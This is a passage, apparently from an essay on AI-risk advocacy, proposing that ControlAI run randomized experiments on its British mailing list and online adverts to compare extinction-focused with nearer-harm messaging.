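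ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about 50,000 of them in Britain. It could send a random half of the British subscribers an email that opens with extinction, and the other half one that opens with nearer harms. If about 5% normally write to a politician when asked, the test could detect a difference of about 0.55 percentage points, by the same formula. Two weeks later, ControlAI could send both groups the same second email, which would make the test an order experiment. It could also count how many people in each group had unsubscribed in the meantime, to measure directly how many the first email had put off.

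Subscribers already care about AI risk, so their responses don't show how newcomers would react. But ControlAI finds new supporters through online adverts, and it could randomise those too. It could compare a short version of its case with a fuller one, though it shouldn't show people an argument it knows is bad just to see what happens.
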